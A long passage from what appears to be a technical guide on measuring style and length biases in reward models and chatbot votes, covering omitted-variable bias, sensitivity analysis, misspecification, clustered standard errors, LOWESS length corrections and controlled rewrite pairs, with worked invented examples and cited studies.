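Scoring four versions of every answer is easy with a reward model but takes a great deal of work with human voters. Some of the combinations, such as a two-sentence answer broken into a list, are also rare in ordinary use, so their scores may reveal little about how the reward model treats ordinary responses. Shares of variance computed from such a collection wouldn't apply to ordinary responses at all. Varying length and lists independently also leaves length tied to completeness, because a language model that has to write a longer answer will usually put more into it.

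## Answer quality that the regression leaves out

The analyst of the invented reward model still has no measure of completeness, so the coefficients of the measured features include part of completeness's effect on the score. A short calculation shows how much.

### Where the extra 0.43 comes from

The invented reward model scores responses as follows:

score = 0.2 × length + 0.3 × lists + 0.5 × completeness + noise

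The best prediction of completeness from the two measured features is:

completeness = 0.5 × length + 0 × lists + remainder

Lists get a coefficient of zero here even though they have a correlation of 0.3 with completeness. That correlation is exactly what one would expect from their shared connection with length (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so once length is in the equation, lists carry no further information about completeness. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

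score = 0.45 × length + 0.30 × lists + (0.5 × remainder + noise)

The part in brackets is uncorrelated with length and lists, so it becomes part of the regression's error term. Leaving out completeness therefore raises the coefficient of length from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, while the coefficient of lists stays at 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30.

*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) summarises the bias as the omitted variable's "impact times its imbalance". The impact is the omitted variable's own coefficient, here 0.5. The imbalance is how much the omitted variable differs between responses that are one unit apart on the feature and equal on the other measured features. It is 0.5 for length and 0 for lists. There is no bias if either the impact or the imbalance is zero.

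The formula also explains the slope of 0.63 that the analyst found by regressing on length alone. That regression left out lists and completeness. Lists have an impact of 0.3 and an imbalance of 0.6, which adds 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the slope, and completeness adds 0.25. With length's own effect of 0.2, the total is 0.63.

More responses would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. With 1,000 responses, the 95% confidence interval for length would run from about 0.39 to 0.51, and with a million, from 0.448 to 0.452. The errors would not look suspicious either. If all the variables are normally distributed, a different reward model that really added 0.45 for length and 0.30 for lists, with unrelated noise, would produce data with exactly the same pattern, so no test on lengths, lists and scores could distinguish the two models.

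The bias can also be negative, and several biases can cancel. Suppose that the reward model also adds 0.5 points for each standard deviation of accuracy, and that accuracy falls by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length, because longer answers have more room for mistakes. Accuracy is otherwise unrelated to lists and completeness. Leaving out accuracy then lowers the coefficient of length by 0.20. If completeness is left out too, the coefficient is 0.25, close to the correct 0.2. An analyst who measures completeness but not accuracy will get a coefficient of 0, which is further from the correct value.

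### Confounder or mediator

The correct coefficient of 0.2 is the effect of length when completeness is held fixed, which may not be the effect the analyst needs. If a language model writes longer responses because it has more of the answer to give, completeness affects both length and score. Completeness is then a confounder, and the coefficient of 0.45, estimated without it, overstates how much extra length would raise the score.

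If a developer instead tells the language model to write longer answers, and it uses the extra room for steps it would otherwise have skipped, completeness is a mediator. The gain then depends on what the extra words contain:

| Each extra standard deviation of length brings | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Padding only | 0.20 |
| More content, but no more lists | 0.45 |
| More content and more lists | 0.63 |

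The last two figures assume that the instruction changes content and lists by as much as they already differ between long and short answers. The correlations are the same whether completeness causes length, length causes completeness, or each partly causes the other. An analyst who rewrites the responses can choose which of these changes to make, but one who has only existing responses must rely on knowledge of how the language model produced them.

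A feature's role also depends on the research question. Length is a mediator in AlpacaEval's correction, but it is the cause in a study of length's own effect.

One equation therefore can't give the total effect of every feature in it. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, describe this mistake in medical research, where a single table often lists the coefficients of the treatment and all the control variables as if they were comparable. In the invented example, suppose that completeness leads to longer answers with more lists. The full equation gives completeness a coefficient of 0.5, which leaves out the points it earns through length and lists. Its total effect is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.69, which the analyst would get by regressing the score on completeness alone. Estimating the effect of length, however, requires an equation that includes completeness. *Reflection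 on modern methods*, a paper on regression in medicine, argues more generally that a different cause usually needs a different model.

Revel and colleagues' regression of reward scores probably has the same limitation. Its negative coefficient for coherence leaves out any increase in reward that occurs because coherence makes a reply more helpful.

Some variables don't belong in the equation. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* warns about colliders, which are variables caused by two others. Holding a collider fixed can create a false association between its causes. A user's thumbs-up may be a collider. If users approve of answers that are either long or accurate, the short answers they approve of will tend to be accurate. Adding approval to the equation could then make length look harmful to the score when it isn't.

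### Human ratings as a measure of quality

The obvious remedy for a missing measure of quality is to ask people to rate it. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did this for AI judges. They wanted to know whether judges favour their own responses, which requires separating favouritism from the possibility that the judge simply writes better answers. Nine language models answered 596 prompts, and the same nine then served as judges of all 5,364 responses. Three trained raters also scored every response on six qualities, including completeness, conciseness and helpfulness. The basic equation was:

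judge's score = constants + β × mean human score + bonus for the judge's own responses + bonus for models from the same company

The constants account for some judges being more lenient than others and some qualities getting higher scores. As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues added each response's length relative to the other responses to the same prompt. The judges tended to give longer responses higher scores, both overall and on each quality, but this association effectively disappeared once the equation included the human scores.

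This suggests that the judges gave longer responses higher scores because those responses were better. But the result has another possible explanation, which is that the human raters liked length as much as the judges did. Suppose the invented reward model is a judge instead, and that human raters score responses like this:

human score = 0.4 × length + 1 × completeness

The judge's scores then follow

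judge's score = 0.5 × human score + 0.3 × lists + noise

and length has a coefficient of exactly zero, although the judge still gives 0.2 points for every standard deviation of padding. When human scores are in the equation, the coefficient of length measures how far the judge's taste for length differs from the raters'. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people and judges share any preference for length or style.

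Human ratings are also noisy. Agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.28 across the six qualities and reached 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but alpha is low when nearly all scores are high, because agreement by chance is then likely. If one rater has a reliability of 0.28, the mean of three has a reliability of about 0.54. In the invented example, controlling for a measure of completeness that noisy would lower length's coefficient from 0.45 to 0.33, while a noise-free measure would lower it to 0.2.

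Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the problem. More people drown in swimming pools on days with high ice cream sales, because hot weather increases both. In a simulation of 120 summer days, the correlation between ice cream sales and drownings vanished when they controlled for recorded temperature, but only fell from 0.49 to 0.33 when they controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4. In 10,000 repetitions, they found a statistically significant link 92% of the time when they used the ratings, although none existed. Larger samples make this false finding more likely, because they make it easier to detect the confounding that the noisy control failed to remove.

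Noise in the human ratings would have left some of the length association in place, so it can't explain why the association disappeared in Play Favorites, but a preference for length shared by raters and judges could. Showing raters padded and unpadded versions of the same answer would have helped test this explanation.

An analyst can also try to summarise everything else in the text and add the summary to the regression, instead of asking people. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) studies this approach and sets two requirements for the summary. It must capture the parts of the text that affect the outcome, which the paper calls fidelity, and it must preserve overlap, meaning that similar texts exist with and without the feature of interest. These requirements conflict because a summary detailed enough to capture completeness may also reveal the response's length, leaving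 little variation in length to study. The paper assumes that all the confounding is in the text. This assumption suits a reward model, which receives only the prompt and response, better than it suits human voters, who may know things about the topic that neither text mentions.

### Checking an adjusted ranking against other rankings

An analyst who has no measure of each response's quality can still check whether controlling for style makes a ranking of chatbots more accurate. If voters' preference for long, formatted answers is only bias, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to the results of tests that don't depend on anyone's taste.

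Zilinskas and colleagues tried this with their French votes. They compared the raw ranking with one adjusted for formatting and one adjusted for formatting, length and language. The adjustments made a large difference to some chatbots. In the fuller version, 36 of the 116 chatbots moved by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. They then computed rank correlations with seven benchmarks, which score chatbots on set tasks. Three of them are:

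| Benchmark | Chatbots in both | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (combines many tests) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six, but every 95% interval for the change includes zero. On the Epoch index, for example, the interval for the formatting adjustment runs from −0.079 to +0.054. The seven results also aren't independent, because many chatbots appear in several benchmarks. The data don't show that adjustment made the ranking worse, but there is no sign that it brought the ranking closer to capability.

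Chatbots with higher raw ratings also tended to format more, with a correlation of 0.60 between rating and average use of bold, lists and headers. Either formatting wins votes by itself, or better chatbots also organise their answers better. If the second is true, the adjustment removes some of the quality that the ranking should reflect. The benchmarks can't fully settle this, because a programming test provides little evidence of whether formatting makes an answer about housing benefit easier to use.

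In July 2026, turning on style control on the French website moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that these changes look like improvements only to someone who already expects GPT-5.3 to be the better chatbot, and neither model was in the comparison with the Epoch index.

AlpacaEval's correction for length seems to have done better, since it brought the AI judge's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. But Chatbot Arena's ranking comes from human votes, not from tests of capability, and in early 2024 it wasn't adjusted for style. Dubois and colleagues call it a silver standard and accept that its voters may respond to surface features. Their result suggests that the AI judge agreed more with people once its response to length was removed, but it doesn't establish whether people were right to prefer longer answers.

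AlpacaEval's history gives a reason to correct an AI judge's bias even when people share it. The benchmark at first did not correct for length because human annotators in its data also preferred longer answers. Once it became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making answers far longer than people would have rewarded.

The French ranking also moved slightly closer to other people's votes when Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted it for formatting. Its correlation with each of the four versions of Arena's ranking they tried rose by between 0.008 and 0.072, though again every interval includes zero. With the full adjustment, however, its correlation with Arena's raw ranking fell from 0.792 to 0.710, and the interval for that change excludes zero.

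### How strong an omitted property would have to be

An analyst who can't measure quality can at least calculate how strongly an omitted property would have to be related to the feature and the score to explain away a coefficient. This is called sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett describe the omitted property with two shares of variance. One is the share it explains of the variance in the feature that the other measured features don't predict. The other is the share it explains of the variance in the score that the whole equation leaves unexplained. The size of the bias is then:

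bias = standard error × √(df × score share × feature share / (1 − feature share))

Here df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of responses minus the number of coefficients. In the invented example, completeness explains 18% of the leftover variance in length and 34% of the leftover variance in score, and the formula returns the bias of 0.25 found earlier. The analyst doesn't know these two percentages but can try different values.

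To summarise the result in one number, Cinelli and Hazlett propose the robustness value. It is the share that an omitted property would have to explain of both the feature and the score to bring the coefficient to zero:

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |coefficient| / (standard error × √df)

For length in the invented example, f is 0.49 and the robustness value is 38%. Completeness explains less than 38% of the residual variance in length and in reward, so it can't account for the whole coefficient. It still accounts for more than half of the coefficient, so an analyst would be wrong to treat 38% as reassurance about the coefficient's size. A property that explained 22% of the residual variance in both length and reward would be enough to halve the coefficient.

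The robustness value doesn't depend on the number of responses, because the standard error shrinks as √df grows. A large study can therefore have tiny standard errors and fragile coefficients. Revel and colleagues' published results for their later reward model, based on 160,800 pairs, allow a rough calculation if their standard errors are the ordinary kind:

| Feature | Coefficient | Coefficient / standard error | Robustness value |
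|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2.09 | 149 | 31% |
| Eloquent | 0.81 | 116 | 25% |
| Coherent | −0.38 | −35 | 8% |
| Sexually explicit | −0.62 | −16 | 4% |

The coefficient for coherence is 35 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But an unmeasured property could reduce it to zero by explaining 8% of the leftover variance in both coherence and the score, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.29 with each. The coefficient for sexually explicit replies is larger, but a weaker unmeasured property could remove it, because such replies are rare and the label accounts for very little of the variance in score.

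Analysts have to judge whether a property of that strength exists, and comparing it with one they measured can help. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages favoured peace more than others from the same village did. The robustness value was 13.9%. Attackers had singled out women for sexual violence but otherwise struck almost at random, so an omitted cause of injury was unlikely to matter more than gender did. According to the documentation of sensemakr, software that implements the method, a confounder as strong as gender would explain at most 0.9% of the leftover variance in injury and 12.5% of the leftover variance in attitudes, which isn't enough to remove the result.

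Cinelli and Hazlett show that the informal version of such comparisons, which takes a measured variable's strength straight from the regression output, can mislead because the omitted property has already distorted that output. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that several earlier methods can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness when the measured variables are correlated with the omitted one, as length is with completeness.

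The argument from Darfur is also hard to repeat for reward models. The Darfur researchers knew how the attacks had happened and could explain why no hidden cause was likely to be stronger than gender. But developers train reward models to recognise good answers, so some unmeasured aspect of quality may well affect the score more than any feature a program can count.

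## When the equation does not fit the reward model

In the invented example, adding a measure of completeness would give the analyst the correct coefficients, because that reward model adds up its features with constant weights. Real reward models are neural networks and need not work this way. The score might rise with length up to a point and then level off, or code blocks might raise it only when the prompt asks for code. When the form of the fitted equation doesn't match how the scores depend on the features, statisticians call the equation misspecified. Misspecification can distort the coefficients even if the analyst has measured every relevant feature perfectly.

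### A straight line through a curve

Suppose a second invented reward model adds 1 point for every 100 tokens up to 400 tokens and nothing after that. A 250-token response scores 2.5, and every response of 400 tokens or more scores 4. Nothing else affects the score. An analyst regresses score on length in three collections of responses, each spread evenly over a range of lengths:

| Lengths in the collection | Slope per 100 tokens |
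|---|---|
| 100–400 tokens | 1 |
| 400–700 tokens | 0 |
| 100–700 tokens | 0.5 |

The first two slopes are correct within their own ranges. The third is a compromise that correctly predicts the effect of adding 100 tokens only for a response of exactly 350 tokens. This line has an R² of 80%, so the problem is hard to detect from the fit.

Least squares fits the best straight line to the sampled responses, even if the true relationship is curved. In *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014), Buja, Berk and colleagues build on Halbert White's 1980 work and treat coefficients as descriptions of the data rather than constants of the process that produced it. The distinction hardly matters if the true relationship is a straight line, because every range of response lengths then gives the same slope. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines an equation as misspecified if its coefficients depend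 on where the observations fall in the range of the features. An analyst can therefore check for misspecification by fitting the equation separately to short and long responses and comparing the coefficients.

Even the sign of a correctly estimated coefficient can depend on the sample. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the example of an outcome that equals the square of a feature plus noise. The fitted slope is −1 when the feature runs from −1 to 0, 1 when it runs from 0 to 1, and 0 over the whole range. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) constructs a reward model with a similar curve. Its linear coefficient for one feature was 1.0 when the sampled responses averaged 0 on that feature and −1.4 when they averaged −1.5.

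When the score has a curved relationship with one feature, a linear regression can also produce a false coefficient for another. Suppose that in the 100–700 token collection, every response between 300 and 500 tokens contains a list and no other response does. Lists still have no effect on the reward model's score. But the straight line for length predicts too low a score for these mid-length responses, so a regression on length and lists gives lists a coefficient of 0.75 points. Including length in the regression controls only for the part of its effect that a straight line can represent.

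### Effects that differ from case to case

Human votes seem to follow a similar curve. Zilinskas and colleagues split their French votes at the median answer length. Among the shorter answers, a lead of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among the longer ones. This may be because extra words often supply something missing from a short answer, while a long one has already covered the main points. Vocabulary variety showed the opposite pattern, with a lead of one standard deviation associated with 4.5% higher odds among shorter answers and 16.5% among longer ones. Zilinskas and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures, but the gap for length is large.

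The regression on all the votes gave 8.3% for length, much closer to the result for long answers, although each half has about the same number of votes. This is probably because long answers differ by more tokens, and a regression gives more weight to comparisons with larger differences in the feature.

The same weighting applies to a regression of reward scores with prompt fixed effects. For prompts with two responses each, let d be the difference in length and s the difference in score. The formula for a single feature can then be rearranged:

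β = sum of (d × s) / sum of d² = sum of (d² × s/d) / sum of d²

Here s/d is the slope for one prompt, so the pooled coefficient is an average of the prompts' slopes, each weighted by d². Suppose two answers to a coding prompt differ by 100 tokens and the longer scores 1 point higher, while two answers to an essay prompt differ by 300 tokens and score the same. The slopes are 1 and 0 points per hundred tokens, and their plain average is 0.5. Because the essay prompt has nine times the weight, the pooled coefficient is (1 × 1 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 0.1.

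With more responses per prompt, a prompt's weight is the sum of its responses' squared distances from their mean length. If the equation contains other features, the weight counts only the variation in length that those features don't predict. A pooled coefficient therefore mostly describes the prompts whose responses differed most in length, and users may rarely send prompts like those. An analyst who wants an average over ordinary use can estimate a slope for each type of prompt and weight it by how common that type is. Estimating a slope for each individual prompt works badly, because dividing by a small difference in length can give an enormous slope.

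Zilinskas and colleagues estimated separate coefficients for nine types of task. These are some of the changes in the odds of winning a human vote:

| Task | Votes | Bold | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7% | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1% | −6.1% |
| Coding | 9,749 | +28.1% | +13.1% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +23.2% |
| All votes | 137,113 | +19.0% | +0.8% |

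In the separate results, code blocks appear to go with winning on coding prompts and with losing on writing prompts. These associations appear to largely cancel, so an analyst who saw only the bottom row would conclude that voters don't care about code blocks. The evidence is still tentative because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts with keyword rules that nobody has validated on this data, and about a third of the prompts fell into a leftover category.

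Instead of splitting the data, an analyst can add an interaction, which is the product of two variables:

score = a + β₁ × length + β₂ × lists + β₃ × length × lists

The slope of length is now β₁ + β₃ × lists, so β₃ is the change in that slope for each additional unit of lists. β₁ is the slope when lists is zero, which is its average value if lists is standardised. β₁ therefore measures a different quantity from the length coefficient in an equation without the product.

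Formatting features might interact too, for example if bold text helped more in an answer that already had headers. Zilinskas and colleagues added all ten pairwise products of their five formatting features to the regression of human votes. The largest interaction, between headers and code blocks, was −7.1%, and none of the ten remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. A joint test of all ten was significant (p < 0.001), but with 137,113 votes even a very small improvement in fit is enough to reach significance. Adding the products did not increase the number of votes classified correctly, and it changed the coefficients of the five features by at most one percentage point. Zilinskas and colleagues kept the simpler equation, but they warn that the test could have missed particular combinations because some of the features are rare and highly correlated.

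An interaction with the type of conversation was much clearer. In a regression on formatting features, bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, and 7.4% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. Users chose whether to continue, so this doesn't prove that people care less about bold text as they read more.

### Checking the form of the equation

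The easiest check is to plot the errors against each feature. For the reward model that stops rewarding length at 400 tokens, the line fitted to the whole collection predicts scores 0.75 points too high at 100 and 700 tokens and 0.75 too low at 400, so the plotted errors form an upside-down V. Real scores are noisier, and thousands of points can hide this shape, so it helps to group the responses by length and plot the average error in each group.

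If the plot shows a bend, the analyst can let the equation bend as well. A spline joins several lines or curves at chosen points. The simplest one for this example adds a second length feature, which counts only the tokens beyond 400:

score = a + β₁ × length + β₂ × (length beyond 400 tokens)

Least squares gives β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −1 per hundred tokens, so the slope is 1 up to 400 tokens and 0 afterwards. The equation is still a linear regression and can include the other features. An analyst who doesn't know where the bend is can place bends at several lengths and estimate the slopes between them.

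Local regression doesn't require the analyst to place any bends. To estimate the typical score at 300 tokens, it fits a line to a fixed fraction of the responses, those nearest to 300 tokens, and gives the closest ones the most weight. It repeats this along the whole range of lengths. A version called LOWESS then refits the lines several times, giving less weight to responses whose scores are far from the curve.

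Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, corrected reward scores for length by using LOWESS to estimate the typical score at each length and subtracting it from the actual scores. They tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The average absolute rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Deducting a fixed 0.001 points per character lowered it only to 0.21.

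This comparison doesn't show that a curve works better than a straight line, because the fixed deduction was the same for every reward model even though their scores have different scales. A line fitted separately to each model's scores would have reduced the ordinary correlation to zero. When Huang and colleagues combined the deduction with LOWESS, the reward models' RewardBench results rose by an average of 3.11 points, so the correction seems to have removed more bias than quality on these pairs. But the method assumes that longer responses are on average no better than shorter ones, which is wrong if the longer responses are more complete.

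After checking for curves, the analyst can test interactions. Trying every pair quickly becomes impractical, since the 19 labels that Revel and colleagues gave to responses would form 171 pairs. It makes more sense to choose in advance a few pairs that there is a reason to test, such as code blocks with coding prompts.

A flexible learner can search for curves and interactions that the analyst didn't think of. Gradient-boosted trees, for example, add up the predictions of many small sets of yes/no questions about the features, such as whether the response is longer than 380 tokens. For the reward model with a bend at 400 tokens, a linear equation has an R² of 80%, while boosted trees would come close to 100%. A gap like this shows that the linear equation leaves out a curve or interaction, but doesn't identify it. If there is no gap, the form of the equation is probably adequate, but important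 features may still be missing. For the first invented reward model, both methods would explain about 45% of the variance from length and lists, because completeness is not among the features.

The comparison has to use responses that neither method was fitted to, since a flexible learner can fit the noise in its own data. The analyst should also set aside whole prompts instead of single responses, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their wording. An equation with prompt fixed effects has no estimated constant for a new prompt, so it can predict only the differences between responses to that prompt. Extra features often bring only small gains in such tests, and the gains can look larger on the data used for fitting. In the French data, the equation with formatting features classified 63.5% of the human votes correctly, and adding length and the language measures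 raised this to 64.2%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured both figures on the votes they had used for fitting, so some of the gain may not carry over to new votes.

### Dependent responses and multiple tests

Ordinary standard errors assume that the errors of different responses are independent. But responses to the same prompt have correlated errors, as do responses from the same language model and votes from the same person. Suppose 11 language models write 460 responses each, and the errors of two responses from the same model have a correlation of only 0.05. For a feature that is the same in everything a model writes, the true standard error is √(1 + 459 × 0.05) ≈ 4.9 times the ordinary one. The problem is smaller for features that vary freely within each model's responses.

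A clustered bootstrap accounts for this. It draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each one, and refits the equation. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates for each coefficient form its confidence interval. The analyst can resample language models or people instead of prompts. Eshuijs and colleagues, for example, resampled the 11 language models whose replies their AI judge had scored. Intervals based on so few groups are rough, but treating thousands of replies as independent would have made the estimates look far more certain than they were.

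The French data don't record who cast each vote, so Zilinskas and colleagues resampled whole weeks instead of voters. The 95% interval for bold text in their largest equation barely changed, from 8.8–13.6% to 8.7–13.3%. Resampling by week keeps together one person's votes from the same week but not from different weeks, and the researchers don't regard it as a substitute for knowing who voted.

Misspecification also affects the standard errors. The reward model with a bend at 400 tokens has no noise, but the slope of a fitted straight line still varies from sample to sample because each sample contains different lengths. The ordinary formula underestimates this variation by about 10%. The error can be much larger, and in either direction. When Buja and colleagues reanalysed a regression on homelessness in 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, standard errors that remain valid under misspecification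 were between 0.58 and 1.84 times the ordinary ones. With these robust standard errors, the coefficient for industrial land use was 1.5 standard errors above zero instead of 2.8. Most statistical software offers them, and a bootstrap that resamples whole observations gives nearly the same result. Neither method changes the fitted slope, so in the example a correct confidence interval is still centred on 0.5, although the reward does not have that slope on either side of the bend.

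Testing many features creates false findings even when every interval is correct. If 20 features have no effect and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Zilinskas and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false findings among the significant results. For ten tests, the smallest p-value counts as significant if it is below 0.005, the two smallest if both are below 0.01, and so on up to 0.05 for all ten.

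The results by task don't include this correction. Of the 45 intervals (one for each of five features on each of nine tasks), 17 exclude zero. Chance alone would produce about two, so most of the 17 probably reflect real associations, but the intervals don't show which ones.

### A length correction under best-of-n selection

An equation can pass every check on the data used to fit it and still fail when developers use it. Lamparth and colleagues tested the LOWESS correction under best-of-n selection, with each reward model choosing from 64 answers per prompt written by a small language model. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers fitted the correction for five reward models on some of the prompts and tested it on 512 other AlpacaEval prompts and 807 other GSM8K problems.

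On AlpacaEval, the correction did what it was designed to do. The correlation between length and score across all the responses, ignoring its sign, fell from an average of 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection never compares answers to different prompts, so Lamparth and colleagues also computed the correlation within each set of 64 answers and averaged it over the prompts:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
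|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B (Llama) | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork 8B (Qwen) | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork 0.6B (Qwen) | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |
| Allen 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| OpenAssistant (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |

In three of the four recent reward models, the correction strengthened the correlation with length on AlpacaEval, though shorter answers now tended to score higher. On GSM8K, the correlation was stronger in all four, and longer answers tended to score higher. Only the older reward model improved on both datasets.

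The problem probably arose because the correction pooled responses to different prompts, not because its curve was flexible. Pooling mixed differences between prompts with differences within them. In the earlier example with two tax answers and two poems, the pooled slope was −0.66 and the slope within prompts was +0.5. Subtracting the pooled line would bring the overall correlation to zero but raise the slope within prompts to 1.16. A second correction that Lamparth and colleagues tested supports this explanation. It removes a direction linked to length from the reward model's internal representation, which its designers found by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. This correction brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval.

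The LOWESS correction did limited practical damage. On AlpacaEval, an AI judge compared the answers selected with and without the correction. After an adjustment for length, the corrected choices won 48.7% and 48.2% of comparisons for two reward models, slightly more than half for two others, and about half for the fifth. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where the share of the Allen model's selected answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. All the answers came from one small language model. The researchers also used a single setting for the correction, so a better-tuned version might do less harm.

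Training can take responses further from the original sample than selection does. Lamparth and colleagues also trained a language model with a reward model and a length penalty. With the stronger of two penalties, its responses averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty. But its accuracy on trivia questions was 41% instead of 56%, and its answers expressed more confidence. An equation fitted to responses from before training couldn't have shown this. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the responses that selection or training actually produces, and measuring features other than the corrected one. An analyst can do the same with a regression by scoring a new batch of responses after training and refitting the equation.

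## Comparison with controlled pairs

A regression uses responses as language models wrote them. The other way to study a feature is to edit a response so that only that feature changes, then score both versions. The two versions form a controlled pair, and the difference between their scores is the feature's effect on the score of that response. A perfect edit would remove the problems of overlapping features and unmeasured quality, but changing only one feature of a text is hard.

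### What the two methods estimate

The invented reward model adds 0.2 points for each standard deviation of length, 0.3 for lists and 0.5 for completeness. An analyst who doesn't know this could get three different answers for length:

| Method | Points per standard deviation of length |
|---|---|
| Regression on length alone | 0.63 |
| Regression on length and lists | 0.45 |
| Perfect controlled pair | 0.20 |

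In a perfect pair, one version would be longer by one standard deviation of word count, with no added lists or content. Everything else that affects the score would be the same in both versions and cancel in the difference, so a single pair would be enough to find the 0.20. With a real reward model, the effect of padding may vary between responses, so an analyst needs many pairs and reports the average.

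In practice the editor is usually another language model, which tends to do more than it was asked. Suppose it makes each response one standard deviation longer but also adds 0.4 standard deviations of lists and 0.3 of completeness. The score then rises by

0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.47

The extra lists and completeness are off-target changes, and they account for more than half of the gain. The gain is very close to the 0.45 from the two-feature regression, but both figures are more than twice the effect of length alone. The regression estimate is too high because longer responses are usually more complete, and the estimate from the pairs is too high because the editor added lists and content. Agreement between the methods is therefore weak evidence unless the analyst can rule out errors of this kind in at least one of them.

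The 0.47 figure may still be useful to a developer whose chatbot, when asked for longer answers, lengthens them the way the editor does.

### Rewriting twice

Some off-target changes happen whatever the editor is asked to do. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos in nearly every text it rewrites. RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, removes the effect of such changes by rewriting each response twice. For a short response, the procedure is:

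1. Ask a language model to make the response longer and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to make the longer version shorter again, with the same restriction.
3. Subtract the score of the second rewrite from the score of the first.

For a long response, the analyst reverses the order and subtracts the shortened version's score from the re-lengthened version's score. In both cases, GPT-4o has rewritten the two texts being compared, so its general tidying affects both. The estimated effect is the average of the differences.

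One of the examples in Reber and colleagues' paper is an informal, partly uncapitalised answer about first-person shooter games. It scored 0.117, the longer rewrite scored 0.155, and the version that GPT-4o shortened again scored 0.147. The estimated effect of the extra length is 0.038 points with a single rewrite, but only 0.007 when comparing the two rewrites. Most of the gain remained after the shortening, so it probably came from cleaner writing. Across the eight randomly chosen examples that they print, the average effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight examples are too few to estimate the effect. The second average would also be too small if GPT-4o didn't bring the texts all the way back to their original length, so an analyst should measure the lengths of the rewrites too.

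Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. First, the off-target changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when it lengthens a text as when it shortens one. Second, the off-target changes must add an amount to the score that doesn't depend on the feature under study or on the parts of the response that the rewrite leaves alone.

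The invented editor violates the first assumption. Suppose that, besides adding lists and content when it lengthens a response, it also polishes the wording of everything it rewrites, which raises the score by 0.1 points. A short response that scores 0 then scores 0.57 after the editor lengthens it, and 0.10 after the editor removes the added words, lists and content, a difference of 0.47. Rewriting twice removes the effect of the polish from this difference but not the effects of the lists and completeness, because the editor adds them when it lengthens the response and removes them when it shortens it.

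The same thing can happen with sentiment. In another of their examples, GPT-4o made a response about a criminal justice degree more negative by saying the degree is "unable to" provide what the original said it could. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039 and returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. The two rewrites differ in sentiment, but they also make opposite factual claims, and the 0.070 difference between their scores may be mostly a penalty for the false one. Some texts have no clear sentiment to reverse. When GPT-4o had to rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

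### Tests with a known effect

Reber and colleagues checked the method on a feature whose true effect they knew: whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite made it start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Starting with a vowel therefore seems to lower the score by 2 points when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but has no effect when the two rewrites are compared.

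They repeated the test with typos in some of the words. As the share of words with typos grew, the average difference in score between reviews that start with a vowel and reviews that don't became more negative, and so did the estimate from single rewrites. The estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. It would have been hard to separate the effects of typos and opening vowels with a regression that included a typo count, because the two nearly always occurred together.

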